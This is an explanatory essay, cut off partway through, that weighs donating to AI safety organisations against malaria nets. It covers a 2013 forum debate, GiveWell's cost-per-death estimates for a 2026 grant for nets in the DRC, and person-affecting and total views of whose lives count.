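# Donating to AI Safety or to Global Health: How the Choice Depends on Whose Lives Count and on Beliefs About an Intelligence Explosion

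## The choice and the argument behind it

A donor wants to do as much good as possible with $5,000. They could pay for mosquito nets in countries where malaria kills young children, or support an organisation that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People have argued over this choice for more than a decade, mostly within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can help others most.

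The usual example of the global health option is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated nets and works with partners to distribute them to households. Much of its reputation comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that studies the evidence behind health and poverty programmes, estimates what each achieves per dollar and recommends a short list. Dickens (2015), a donor who spent about 100 hours comparing causes, thought AMF probably had the strongest case of any global poverty charity for saving lives effectively.

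In the early arguments, the AI safety option was usually the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In 2013 its staff worked mainly on technical research that they hoped would help someone build an advanced AI that is safe for humanity. MIRI is one of many AI safety organisations, which work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI through research, policy, training or advocacy. Their supporters worry most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In 2013 they feared that an intelligence explosion would lead to such an outcome. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems would build a better one, perhaps faster than people could correct a mistake.

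To compare the two gifts, the donor needs a common unit. The simplest is deaths prevented. A finer unit is the life-year, one year of life for one person. Saving a two-year-old who then lives to 62 yields 60 life-years, while saving a 52-year-old who lives to the same age yields ten. The choice of unit matters because malaria kills mostly small children, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages.

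### Expected value, with an island

The nets are fairly likely to do good, while the AI research has only a small chance of doing so. The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose 500 people live on an island behind a weak sea wall. If the wall fails, everyone drowns and nobody ever resettles the island. A donor can spend $5,000 on medicine that is certain to save one life somewhere else, or on strengthening the wall, which lowers the chance of the flood by 1 in 1,000. Strengthening the wall saves an expected 500 × 1/1,000, or half a life, so the medicine saves more lives in expectation.

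But if the wall holds, another 9,500 people will be born on the island over the coming centuries. A donor who counts their lives too would expect a donation to the wall to save 10,000 × 1/1,000, or ten lives, far more than the medicine would. Then an engineer reports that $5,000 would lower the chance of a flood by only 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit of the wall drops to a tenth of a life, less than that of the medicine, even counting every future islander.

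In this example, a moral judgement changed the answer and a factual estimate changed it back. The choice between AI safety and global health depends on the same two things, but the populations are vastly larger and there are no engineering plans on which to base the estimate.

Philosophers disagree about whether the unborn islanders belong in the sum. On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live, so 9,500 happy lives that never happen are a real loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through being better or worse for particular people. Drowning is terrible for the 500. For the 9,500 there is nobody to whom anything bad has happened. (Person-affecting views come in several versions, which differ over exactly who counts.)

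### What Luke said about people who buy nets

In autumn 2013, a MIRI donor posted an essay, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, on MIRI's discussion forum, LessWrong. The donor doubted that a small nonprofit could develop human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense, and suspected that people who expected this were crediting lone geniuses with what large teams do. The donor still valued MIRI's published research, but wondered in the comments whether a donation might do more through movement building, if what mattered was having safety-conscious people inside those large institutions.

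One commenter who replied, whom the others call Luke, is almost certainly Luke Muehlhauser. He writes that he "helped flip MIRI" towards technical research, and Muehlhauser joined MIRI in 2011 and was its executive director until May 2015, according to the wiki biography *Luke Muehlhauser*.

Luke agreed that it was hard to rank MIRI against three related organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. He found AMF much easier to rank. He assumed that people who gave to it "must care only about beings who happen to be living today", which he called a person-affecting view, or else have a very different model of the world from his, in which the intelligence explosion somehow did not determine the value of the far future.

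Luke's comment was an aside to people who mostly shared his outlook, and he softened it soon after. He added that his list of good places to give was not exhaustive and that GiveWell's work was exciting too, though it had less need of small donors because Good Ventures, a large foundation, already funded it. A forum comment shouldn't be judged as finished philosophy, but this one is a useful place to start because Luke stated bluntly what many supporters of AI safety work believed and tied it to two specific disagreements.

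Within months, the same subject came up with GiveWell itself. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) is a heavily edited dialogue made from emails between Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Muehlhauser. Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell had been somewhat "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future, but denied that public relations had anything to do with it. He wrote that his views had been hard to convey, particularly in the language his questioners tended to use. That is at least a hint that Muehlhauser's two categories did not fit everybody who recommended bed nets.

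### The argument in six premises

Luke's remark needs several unstated steps before it becomes an argument that works. Here is one way to fill them in:

1. The donor ranks gifts by their expected good and picks the highest.
2. People who do not exist yet count as much as people alive today.
3. So many people could live in the future that lasting effects on the far future outweigh anything a gift does in the next few decades.
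4. The course of an intelligence explosion will determine how good the far future is.
5. Another $5,000 for an AI safety organisation makes a good outcome more likely, by enough to matter once premise 3 has done its multiplying.
6. The same $5,000 spent on nets does less than that for the far future.

Therefore the $5,000 does more good at the AI safety organisation.

Anyone who accepts all six premises has to accept the conclusion. It follows, as Luke claims, that a donor who has thought it through and still buys bed nets must reject at least one premise. But Luke named only two that such a donor might reject, the equal standing of future people (premise 2) and the decisive role of the intelligence explosion (premise 4), and took the other four for granted.

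Premise 1 is easy to miss because it looks like common sense, but Luke needs it to infer a donor's beliefs from their donation. A donor could agree with Luke about future generations and AI and still buy bed nets, either out of a sense of duty towards the very poor or because they prefer a gift whose results others can check, even if its expected value is lower.

The argument also does not show that a donor who cares only about people now alive should buy nets. An AI catastrophe in the lifetimes of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would kill them too. In the island example, the wall did half as much good as the alternative when only living islanders counted. If the population had been large enough or the wall effective enough, the wall would have done more good even without counting the unborn.

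### The exits other commenters found

The replies to Luke mostly challenged premise 5. One commenter pointed out that a donor might believe that MIRI and the three groups named with it would have no effect on the intelligence explosion or the far future. Another answered that Luke was talking specifically about people who give to AMF, and that donors have more than five options. A donor with a low opinion of those four groups could look for a better one.

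That answer works against a donor who thinks these particular organisations are useless, but much less well against one who thinks nobody yet knows how to push an intelligence explosion in a good direction. Another commenter made a similar point, suggesting that extra donations to the groups on Luke's list might not *reliably* improve the far future. Luke acknowledged that research could backfire, because public progress on safe AI might help others build an unsafe one. He wrote that MIRI was concentrating for now on work that was safe to publish.

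Another objection came from a commenter who argued that good research tends to attract funding, so the research that happens only because of a small donor will usually be the least valuable. The commenter thought that AI research depends on quality, whereas fighting malaria depends on quantity. The objection holds only if funders can recognise good research and want to pay for it, and Luke saw little sign of that in 2013, when better-funded organisations struck him as "lackadaisical" about AI safety. Yet he had used the same kind of reasoning when he said that GiveWell had less need of small donors. Whether it also applies to AI safety depends on how much funding is available, which can change from year to year.

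In the liveliest exchange, about Premise 6, a commenter suggested that nets might do more for the intelligence explosion than AI research does. If the explosion is a very long way off, the best preparation might be to keep humanity prosperous until the research becomes useful. The scornful reply was that AMF is about the best known way of saving lives soon and reliably, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the best way of influencing a future intelligence explosion. The reply compared this to expecting the local kitten shelter to be the best way of saving human lives right now. The commenter conceded that even if nets did beat AI research at this, they were unlikely to be the best option of all, so believing that they beat AI research would not justify choosing them.

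The suggestion also depended on when human-level AI would arrive. Luke wrote in 2013 that if it came "surprisingly soon, say in 20 years", which would be 2033, MIRI and its allies might be the only chance of a good outcome. A donor who expects an intelligence explosion within a decade or so can't rely much on general prosperity to prepare for it.

Two years later, Dickens worried that AI safety work might lack useful feedback, an objection nobody in these replies had spelled out. Dickens gave future beings the same moral status as existing ones and held that almost all value lies in the far future, which is more than premises 2 and 3 require. Dickens nonetheless kept AMF as a fallback, to fund if none of the more speculative charities could produce enough evidence. Dickens quotes Jeff Kaufman, another donor, who observed that AI safety researchers might prove theorems and win the respect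 of mathematicians, but that if they had misjudged which theorems would be useful, their work would still seem to be going well and they would have no way to find out.

Dickens reports that Kaufman thought the difficulty of knowing how to affect the far future was reason enough to stick with short-term causes. This position differs from both of Luke's, because someone can hold it while caring about every future generation and expecting an intelligence explosion to settle their fate. Dickens took the argument seriously, having earlier given to GiveWell's top charities for much the same reason, but decided that the far future matters so much that a donor should support work on it wherever an organisation shows reasonable signs of competence. MIRI was one of Dickens's three finalists, but the money went to Raising for Effective Giving, which raised donations for MIRI and an animal charity evaluator,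 among others.

Each premise, then, has somebody who might reasonably reject it, and each calls for a different kind of test.

| Premise | What a donor who rejects it might think | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank gifts by expected good | A result that others can check deserves extra weight | Comparing a measured estimate with a guess |
| 2. Future people count equally | Failing to create a happy person harms nobody | Whose lives count; Giving when unsure which moral view is right |
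| 3. The far future outweighs the present | Humanity's future may be short, or few effects last | What changes when future generations count |
| 4. An intelligence explosion decides the far future | It may never come, or may settle less than Luke supposed | How beliefs about an intelligence explosion change the comparison |
| 5. The extra money helps | Nobody knows what would work, or another funder would have paid | What AI safety donations buy for people alive now; Comparing a measured estimate with a guess; What an extra dollar does in 2026 |
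| 6. Nets do less for the far future | Healthier and richer societies may handle the future better | What a donation to malaria nets buys; What changes when future generations count |

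## What a donation to malaria nets buys

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. About 70% of them are African children under five, and about 11% of all malaria deaths occur in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). In August 2026 GiveWell announced $276 million for AMF to supply nets there, nearly three times its previous largest grant, according to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*. The grant is a good example of what a donation to nets achieves because GiveWell published much of its reasoning and tested part of it against new data.

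According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), AMF will buy 92 million nets for distribution between 2027 and 2029, and GiveWell expects this to prevent about 67,000 deaths. About $180 million will buy nets for all 26 provinces. Another $54 million will pay for a second round in five provinces with especially severe malaria, if the national malaria programme and its partners agree. The rest of the money will pay for delivering nets in some provinces and for surveys to check that the nets reach homes and stay usable.

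GiveWell's staff calculated the figure of 67,000 by multiplying a series of estimates, because deaths that won't happen can't be counted.

### How many children malaria kills

GiveWell first estimates the share of children in the DRC who die before their fifth birthday from any cause. The Global Burden of Disease study, a large international research project, puts the share at 6.8%, and a United Nations group puts it at 9.0%. The Demographic and Health Survey, which asks women in door-to-door interviews about the children they have borne, puts it at 9.3%. GiveWell uses the simple average, 8.4%, or about one child in 12.

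The second estimate is malaria's share of those deaths. GiveWell attributes 35.5% of them directly to malaria, then adds 0.569 indirect deaths for every direct one, to count children who die of something else but would have lived without malaria. This brings the total share to about 56% (35.5% × 1.569). GiveWell includes indirect deaths because child deaths often fall by more after malaria control begins than the drop in malaria alone would explain.

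Together, these figures mean that malaria contributes to the deaths of nearly 5% of Congolese children before they turn five, or a little under 1% a year. GiveWell uses a rate of 0.88% a year for children without nets. The equivalent rate was 0.73% for a recent grant in Nigeria and 0.25% in Zambia. Nets cost about the same everywhere, so each dollar prevents more deaths where the death rate is higher.

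### How much a net helps

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers gave nets to some communities and not to others. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) reviewed 23 studies. In the five trials that compared treated nets with no nets and counted child deaths, which covered about 200,000 people, child mortality from all causes was 17% lower with nets. GiveWell uses this review to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. The estimate varies partly because mosquitoes in some areas have become resistant to the insecticide.

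Trials in other countries might not predict what nets do in the DRC today, so GiveWell looked for an effect in the 2023–24 Demographic and Health Survey. Net campaigns reach the DRC's provinces at different times, so a family on one side of a provincial border may have new nets while a nearby family on the other side has old ones or none. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell compares child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of these borders. It also compares deaths among children born just after a campaign with deaths among those born in the same province just before it. Parents don't time births around net deliveries, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

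GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that in rural areas with a lot of malaria, under-five mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among children born in the year after a net campaign. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the nets did nothing. The evidence is stronger when all the groups born after a campaign are tested together, because a pattern like theirs would turn up only about 2% of the time if campaigns had no effect. GiveWell concluded that campaigns significantly reduced the overall risk of child death, but the numbers are a bit less decisive than that.

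The size of the effect is about what GiveWell expected. In its model, nets cut malaria deaths by 28% in the first year, and malaria may account for up to half of child deaths in these areas, so total deaths should fall by 14% at most. In April 2026, GiveWell staff had described an earlier result on the organisation's podcast, a 27% fall in the risk of death from any cause, which came from a different statistical method. That is nearly double the 14% maximum, so the later result fits the model better. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

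An older study of the DRC used a similar design. Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality*, used survey data on 52,656 children to study the net campaigns of 2009 to 2013. They found a 41% fall in under-five mortality in rural areas with above-median malaria risk, and no effect where the risk was below the median. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that nets have no effect in the worst-affected parts of the DRC, but the size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

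### How long the protection lasts

Nets tear, and the insecticide wears off. GiveWell found that more than 80% of Congolese babies under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, but only around 50% did two years later and about 20% after three years. Campaigns in the DRC have taken place every 30 to 40 months, which leaves many children with little protection for a year or more. This is the reason for the second round in the five worst provinces. For a 2023 grant, GiveWell estimated that the average net in the DRC provides the equivalent of only 1.2 years of full protection.

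GiveWell assumes that 8% of nets go missing before delivery. It also hired a Congolese research group to interview people in five provinces, from health officials to mothers in villages. The interviewers heard about nets tied together into ropes for log barges and about a family that got extra nets because their daughter was the distributor's girlfriend. They also heard about a distributor who trekked 40 kilometres into the forest to reach a religious community that rejects Western medicine but wanted the nets. The staff member who described these interviews said the report would have been much more negative if they had been the only evidence.

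### What other funders would have done

The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell calculates that the DRC will end up with only 46 million more than it would have had without the grant, at about $6 per additional net. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets for the DRC. GiveWell now expects it to spend about the same amount on delivery alone. Dividing the grant by all 92 million nets would give a price of $3 each, but it would credit GiveWell's donors with nets that the Global Fund would have supplied anyway.

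The gain is still large because the Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, and the DRC needs more than that. GiveWell estimates that without its grant, about 16 of the 26 provinces would have had no mass campaign in 2027–2029. Without a campaign, only about a quarter of children would sleep under a net.

### From dollars to deaths

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) includes a worked example for Uganda, where a net cost $4.25 to deliver. GiveWell assumed that people use 63% of the nets they receive, that 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and that 17% of those people are under five. Covering one more young child therefore cost about $22, and $1 million covered about 45,000 of them. With two years of effective protection each, that came to about 89,000 child-years.

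Without nets, 0.64% of these children would have died of malaria each year, or about 570 in all. Nets cut the risk by 51%, which averts about 290 deaths at roughly $3,400 each. GiveWell then made other adjustments, the biggest being a 32% reduction for money that other funders would have spent on nets anyway, and reached about $5,000 per death averted.

For the DRC grant, the division is short:

- $276 million ÷ 67,000 deaths = about $4,100 per death averted.
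- If a saved child lives another 60 years, $4,100 ÷ 60 = roughly $70 per life-year.

A net costs $6, and it takes nearly 700 additional nets to avert one death. At that rate, a $5,000 donation would avert about 1.2 deaths and add about 73 life-years.

These two figures are useful but incomplete. Sixty years is an assumption, and nets also save some older children and adults, who have fewer years ahead of them. However, the division leaves out other benefits, such as the illness that nets prevent and what healthier children go on to earn. It also excludes any effect that saving children has on later generations.

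A donor also can't contribute to this particular grant now, because GiveWell has already funded it. GiveWell (2021, updated annually) warns that the next donation may do less good than the average one, because the best opportunities get money first. It adds that a donation to one of its top charities often just frees GiveWell's own money for another top charity.

### GiveWell's benchmark

To compare programmes that prevent deaths with those that raise incomes, GiveWell measures value in units equal to the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. Its benchmark is the value of giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, counting only what the money lets them consume. According to GiveWell's guide to its estimates, this benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for roughly every $330.

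In its 2023 report on nets, GiveWell valued averting a young child's death from malaria at 116 units and averting the death of anyone over five at 73. If those weights still apply, averting a young child's death for $4,100 is about nine times as cost-effective as the benchmark, while GiveWell estimates about 16 times for the DRC grant. The difference must come largely from benefits other than averting young children's deaths, above all higher earnings in adulthood.

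Those earnings are among the less certain parts of the model. In 2023 they made up 25% to 40% of the benefits of nets, and GiveWell said it was nervous about relying on them so much. The evidence comes from two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria, and GiveWell had already discounted their results by 70%. A donor who doubts the income gains, or who doesn't want to weigh deaths against consumption, can ignore the multiples and use the cost per death averted.

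By GiveWell's estimates, the DRC nets do 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, but only roughly four or five times as much as GiveDirectly, the best-known charity that gives cash to poor households. GiveWell used to base the benchmark on GiveDirectly, but new research led it to rate that programme three to four times higher than before. In November 2025 GiveWell ended that link and left the benchmark about where it was.

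GiveWell currently funds programmes that it expects to reach at least 6 times the benchmark. When its staff varied the assumptions behind the DRC grant, the middle half of the results ran from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark. If the cost of averting a death is inversely proportional to these multiples, it would range from about $12,000 down to $3,200, and would be above $12,000 in a quarter of the results. GiveWell warns that its estimates "should not be taken literally".

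### How the grant compares with GiveWell's other charities

GiveWell recommends four top charities. The averages below, from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, cover money that it directed to them in 2022–2024.

| Charity | What it provides | Cost of providing it | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements for young children | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
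| Malaria Consortium | Preventive medicine during the malaria season | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| New Incentives | Small payments to parents in northern Nigeria who have their babies vaccinated | $146 per additional baby vaccinated | $4,500 |
| AMF | Insecticide-treated nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

The DRC grant's cost per life saved, $4,100, is below AMF's average because that average includes places with much less malaria. Costs vary just as much within the other programmes. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for the same preventive medicine, and it expected to save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, but $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell rounds the averages up to the next $500 and does not treat the cheapest charity in the table as the best place to give. These differences hardly matter for the choice between nets and AI safety, and a donor can assume a cost of several thousand dollars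 per life for any of the four programmes.

### Where the estimate is weakest

Few children who die in the DRC have a reliable diagnosis, and GiveWell thinks its estimate of malaria's share of these deaths, 56%, could be off by 30% in either direction. The best check comes from Sierra Leone, where researchers took tissue samples from children after death. GiveWell's method gives 56% there too, but the researchers found malaria somewhere in the chain of causes in 43% of 294 deaths. If 43% were also right for the DRC and nothing else changed, the cost per death averted would rise from $4,100 to about $5,400.

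Malaria deaths are hard to identify without tissue samples. Interviews about children's deaths are a common substitute for a medical examination. *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model to biologically confirmed causes of death* tested an AI model on records of such interviews, and the model identified only 60 of the 130 deaths that tissue samples had traced to malaria.

Another worry is how well the trial results apply to nets handed out today. The trials followed people for about a year on average and used an older kind of net that owners had to re-treat with insecticide. In some trials, staff visited homes to encourage people to use the nets. Mosquitoes have since grown more resistant to insecticide, so GiveWell reduced its estimate of the effect by 5% to 30% in its 2023 report. Newer nets with a second active ingredient help with this.

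Child mortality has also fallen far since the trials. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a critique of GiveWell's 2021 model, argues that nets probably avert a smaller share of deaths now than they did then, and that extra nets might conceivably save nobody. GiveWell had scaled the trials' 17% reduction up to about 30%. Using 17% instead raised the critique's own estimate of the cost of saving a life from $11,400 to $20,500.

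The new survey partly answers this question. It covers modern nets in a country where about a third of young children still test positive for malaria. Its central estimate is a 16% fall in deaths from all causes, very close to the trials' 17%, but the confidence interval just includes zero, so the result is not conclusive.

The size of the grant creates risks. GiveWell will provide roughly two thirds of the money for nets in the DRC in this round, and it worries that other funders may respond by spending less on malaria there. AMF has little experience of running distribution itself, and the national programme will have to coordinate 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous funding round.

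GiveWell has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, which it estimates will save over 235,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026). Yet about as many people die of malaria now as a few years ago. In *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026), GiveWell said its malaria team planned a report on why malaria hasn't declined despite this funding.

Population growth is probably part of the answer. Malaria cases in the World Health Organization's African region fell from 370 per 1,000 people at risk in 2000 to 226 in 2019, according to WHO figures quoted in a comment on the forum post *Why is it so hard to know if you're helping*. The rate was still 223 in 2022, so progress per person has nearly stopped. Nets that last two years also have to be replaced just to keep deaths from rising.

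The other part is that the number of lives saved is small compared with the uncertainty in the worldwide death toll. Even if all 235,000 of those lives were saved within five years, that would be 47,000 a year. The World Health Organization's estimate of malaria deaths in 2024 runs from 561,000 to 738,000, a range more than three times as wide. The worldwide toll would look the same whether GiveWell's nets were working as well as it believes or only half as well.

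## Whose lives count: person-affecting and long-run views

Almost everybody agrees that a child who might die of malaria counts. Much of the case for AI safety work rests on people who may never exist, and it is harder to say whether they count. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley compares two ways to donate $4,500. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child, who then lives another 70 good years. Giving it to an organisation that works against nuclear war raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Thornley supposes that if humanity survives, 10¹⁷ good lives will follow, each about 70 years long. The expected gain is then 10¹⁷ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10 lives, or 700 years, which is ten times the gain from saving the child.

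Thornley rejects person-affecting views but grants that they are perhaps the most natural way to resist this calculation, because nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The classic defence of this thought is Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics had objected that utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does most for people's happiness, would oblige everyone to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that they had misread the theory. It holds that everyone should be as happy as possible, which means that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A couple without children have not broken this rule, because there is nobody they have failed to make happy.

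Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but none of the existing Fervians will be any happier. Narveson thinks a happy birth raises general happiness in the same misleading way. The neighbours are no happier, and neither is the baby, because it did not exist before. Narveson adds that people ought to keep their promises, but nobody concludes that they ought to make as many promises as they can.

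Thornley quotes Narveson's 1973 slogan for the person-affecting view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

People who accept the slogan also avoid some unwelcome conclusions. On the total view, a world of many people with wonderful lives is worse than some much larger world of people whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to shape this field, called this the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most moral philosophers still find it repugnant, although some argue that almost every credible theory leads to a version of it.

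### Clare's child

Parfit also found the best-known objection to person-affecting views, and he returned to it in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). In his example, a woman called Clare knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills the child at 40. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child who lives to 80. Most people think she should wait.

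If Clare waited two months, a different egg and sperm would meet, so the child who lived to 80 would be somebody else. The child she could conceive now would never exist, and would miss 40 good years that are well worth having. Conceiving now therefore makes nobody worse off, and is not wrong under a strict person-affecting principle. Parfit contrasts Clare with Ruth, who is already pregnant and refuses a painless treatment that would let the child she is carrying live to 80 instead of 40. Only Ruth's choice makes someone worse off, yet both women seem to have acted wrongly.

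This is the non-identity problem, and it applies to public policy as well as to parents' choices. Parfit imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy, which causes floods and heat waves that kill many people several centuries later. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, until eventually nobody alive would have existed under the more expensive policy. The victims can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. Parfit thought the community had plainly done something wrong anyway.

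Some philosophers accept the awkward result. David Boonin argues that parents in Clare's position do no wrong, and that this conclusion seems implausible but isn't. Others hold that Clare has a reason to wait, but a weaker one than Ruth has to take the treatment. A third group changes how outcomes are compared. A *narrow* view compares each person only with the same person in the other outcome. A *wide* view also compares different people, so Clare's actual child is compared with the child she could have had. On a wide view, Clare should wait if she is going to have a child, but she may also have no children at all. Someone who holds this view can therefore care how well people live in 2300 without caring how many of them there are.

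### Four views and three cases

Presentism counts only people who exist now. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whichever option the donor chooses. The total view counts everyone who ever lives. The asymmetry is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. It concerns only people whose existence depends on the choice, so a donor has to combine it with a view about everyone else. The table pairs it with necessitarianism.

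| View | Extinction tomorrow | A child saved by a net | A catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Terrible for the 8 billion people alive; the missing generations are no loss | Counts only if the child exists when the donor gives | Bad only for people alive now who would still be living then |
| Necessitarianism | The same | Counts if the child would exist with or without the gift | Bad for everyone who would exist by then whatever the donor does |
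| Asymmetric view | Terrible for the 8 billion, but it also prevents future misery | As for necessitarianism, except that preventing a miserable life always counts | Bad for the victims, but it prevents later misery |
| Total view | Loses the 8 billion and every happy life that would have followed | Counts whenever the child is conceived | Almost as bad as extinction tomorrow |

The views differ most in the last column. Suppose everyone lives to 70. A catastrophe in 50 years would shorten the lives of people now under 20 by an average of ten years. If they make up about a third of the population, a presentist counts a loss of roughly three years for each person alive today. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, puts the loss from sudden extinction at about 40 years per person. Delaying the catastrophe by half a century therefore removes more than nine tenths of the harm a presentist counts,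 even though the later catastrophe might kill more people.

Presentists count only people who exist now, so they have no objection to a harm that is delayed long enough. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives the example of planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer, which harms nobody who exists now. The post suggests that a necessitarian can still object on behalf of the people who will be there when it goes off.

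It is hard to say who those people are. Bostrom argues that any action with a significant effect on the future will change which sperm fertilise which eggs, so there are typically no future people whose well-being depends on what anyone does now, apart from those already in the womb. On a narrow reading, almost nobody born decades from now would exist under both of the donor's options, so necessitarianism comes close to presentism. A commenter on the forum post made the same point and suggested that the view would have to be about population sizes or counterparts instead of particular people. That is a wide view, which can count almost everyone alive in 2076.

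### Nets for children who do not exist yet

Thornley describes the person saved by a gift to AMF as someone who "exists right now". But many of the children who will sleep under AMF's nets do not exist yet, since the nets for the DRC will reach homes only in 2027–2029.

A presentist who gives at the end of 2026 might count every child conceived by then, the last of whom will be born around the end of September 2027. If births are spread evenly, about 15% of children under five in mid-2028 (9 months out of 60) will have been born after that date and so won't count. A net handed out in mid-2028 will be halfway through its two useful years in mid-2029, when the share will be 35%. For a net handed out at the end of 2029, the share starts at 45% and reaches 65% a year later.

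A strict presentist has to leave these children out of the count. If they account for 35% of the deaths averted, the cost per death averted rises from $4,100 to about $6,300 ($4,100 ÷ 0.65). A presentist who counts only children already born at the end of 2026 would leave out half of the deaths averted, and the cost would be $8,200. These figures assume that everyone saved is a child under five and that malaria is equally deadly throughout those years. If it kills more babies than four-year-olds, the share left out should be larger.

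Necessitarians lose much less. A child conceived in 2027 in a village that gets its nets in mid-2028 would almost certainly have existed without them. Only children conceived after the nets arrive might not have existed otherwise, because nets can change who falls ill and therefore when couples conceive. In mid-2029 those children make up about 5% of the under-fives. A wide view counts even them, because some child would be living there with or without the nets.

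Even with the discount, nets are a good buy on every one of these views. The discount matters because it shows that, under presentism, a child in the DRC does not count if conceived in January 2027 instead of December 2026, a distinction few people who give to AMF can have intended.

### Why neutrality is hard to keep

The slogan faces problems even when nobody's identity is in doubt. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, which Thornley published as EJT (2024), sets out an argument by the philosopher Tomi Francis. In his example, a hundred people exist, and it is possible to create ten billion more. The numbers stand for how well each person's life goes.

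| Outcome | The 100 existing people | The 10 billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, since everyone who already exists gains and the new people have good lives. C seems better than B, since a hundred people lose a little while ten billion gain a great deal. If "better than" is transitive, these two comparisons imply that C is better than A. But C is A with ten billion happy people added, so adding them was an improvement after all.

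A defender of neutrality can reply that the ranking of two outcomes depends on which others are available. B may be better than A only when C is unavailable, because when C is possible, choosing B is unfair to the ten billion. EJT is unconvinced, and it does seem odd to call B unjust when it gives everyone the same good life. The defender can also stop ranking outcomes and talk only about what people are permitted to do. Creating happy people could make the world better without anyone having a duty to do it.

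Wide views have problems too. Suppose someone must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (100). A wide view requires them to choose Bobby. Now suppose two levers control the two births separately. A wide view lets the person create Amy, because her life is good, and then decline to create Bobby, because nobody has to create happy people. But if the levers are tied together, so that a single choice settles both births, the same result is wrong. Some wide views avoid this by making present duties depend on past choices, but then a friend who wanted advice about having a child would first have to describe the children they had already had or decided not to have.

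Calling the addition of a person "neutral" can't mean that it leaves the world exactly as good as before. If adding Eve at a wellbeing level of 50 did that, and so did adding her at 80, then the two results would be equally good, although Eve is plainly better off at 80. So perhaps a world with Eve in it is neither better nor worse than the world without her, nor equally good. In that case, the ranking of worlds is incomplete.

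But the gaps can prevent a real harm from counting as making the world worse. Suppose that adding Eve at 80 leaves Adam, who already exists, 5 points worse off. This is still better than adding her at 50 without affecting Adam, because she gains 30 and he loses only 5. If the original world were better than the one where Adam loses 5, it would also have to be better than the one with Eve at 50, and neutrality rules that out. So the original world is not better, even though Adam is worse off when Eve is added. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". According to Harvard University's *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, Broome suggested that the problem probably gives us reason to drop the intuition, but dropping it seems to make matters even worse, because a theory of value must then take account of every future change in population. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*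 (2009) responds that neutrality can survive if it is interpreted correctly.

None of this proves the total view. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys theorems showing that no way of ranking populations can satisfy every condition on certain lists of plausible conditions. A counterintuitive result is not enough reason to reject person-affecting views, since every rival view has one too.

### Would extinction be welcome?

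Person-affecting views usually rest on the claims that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. Together these claims support Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people, but they also imply that creating a miserable person is not bad, which hardly anyone accepts. Narveson thought people had a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, because once the child exists, they have inflicted misery on somebody.

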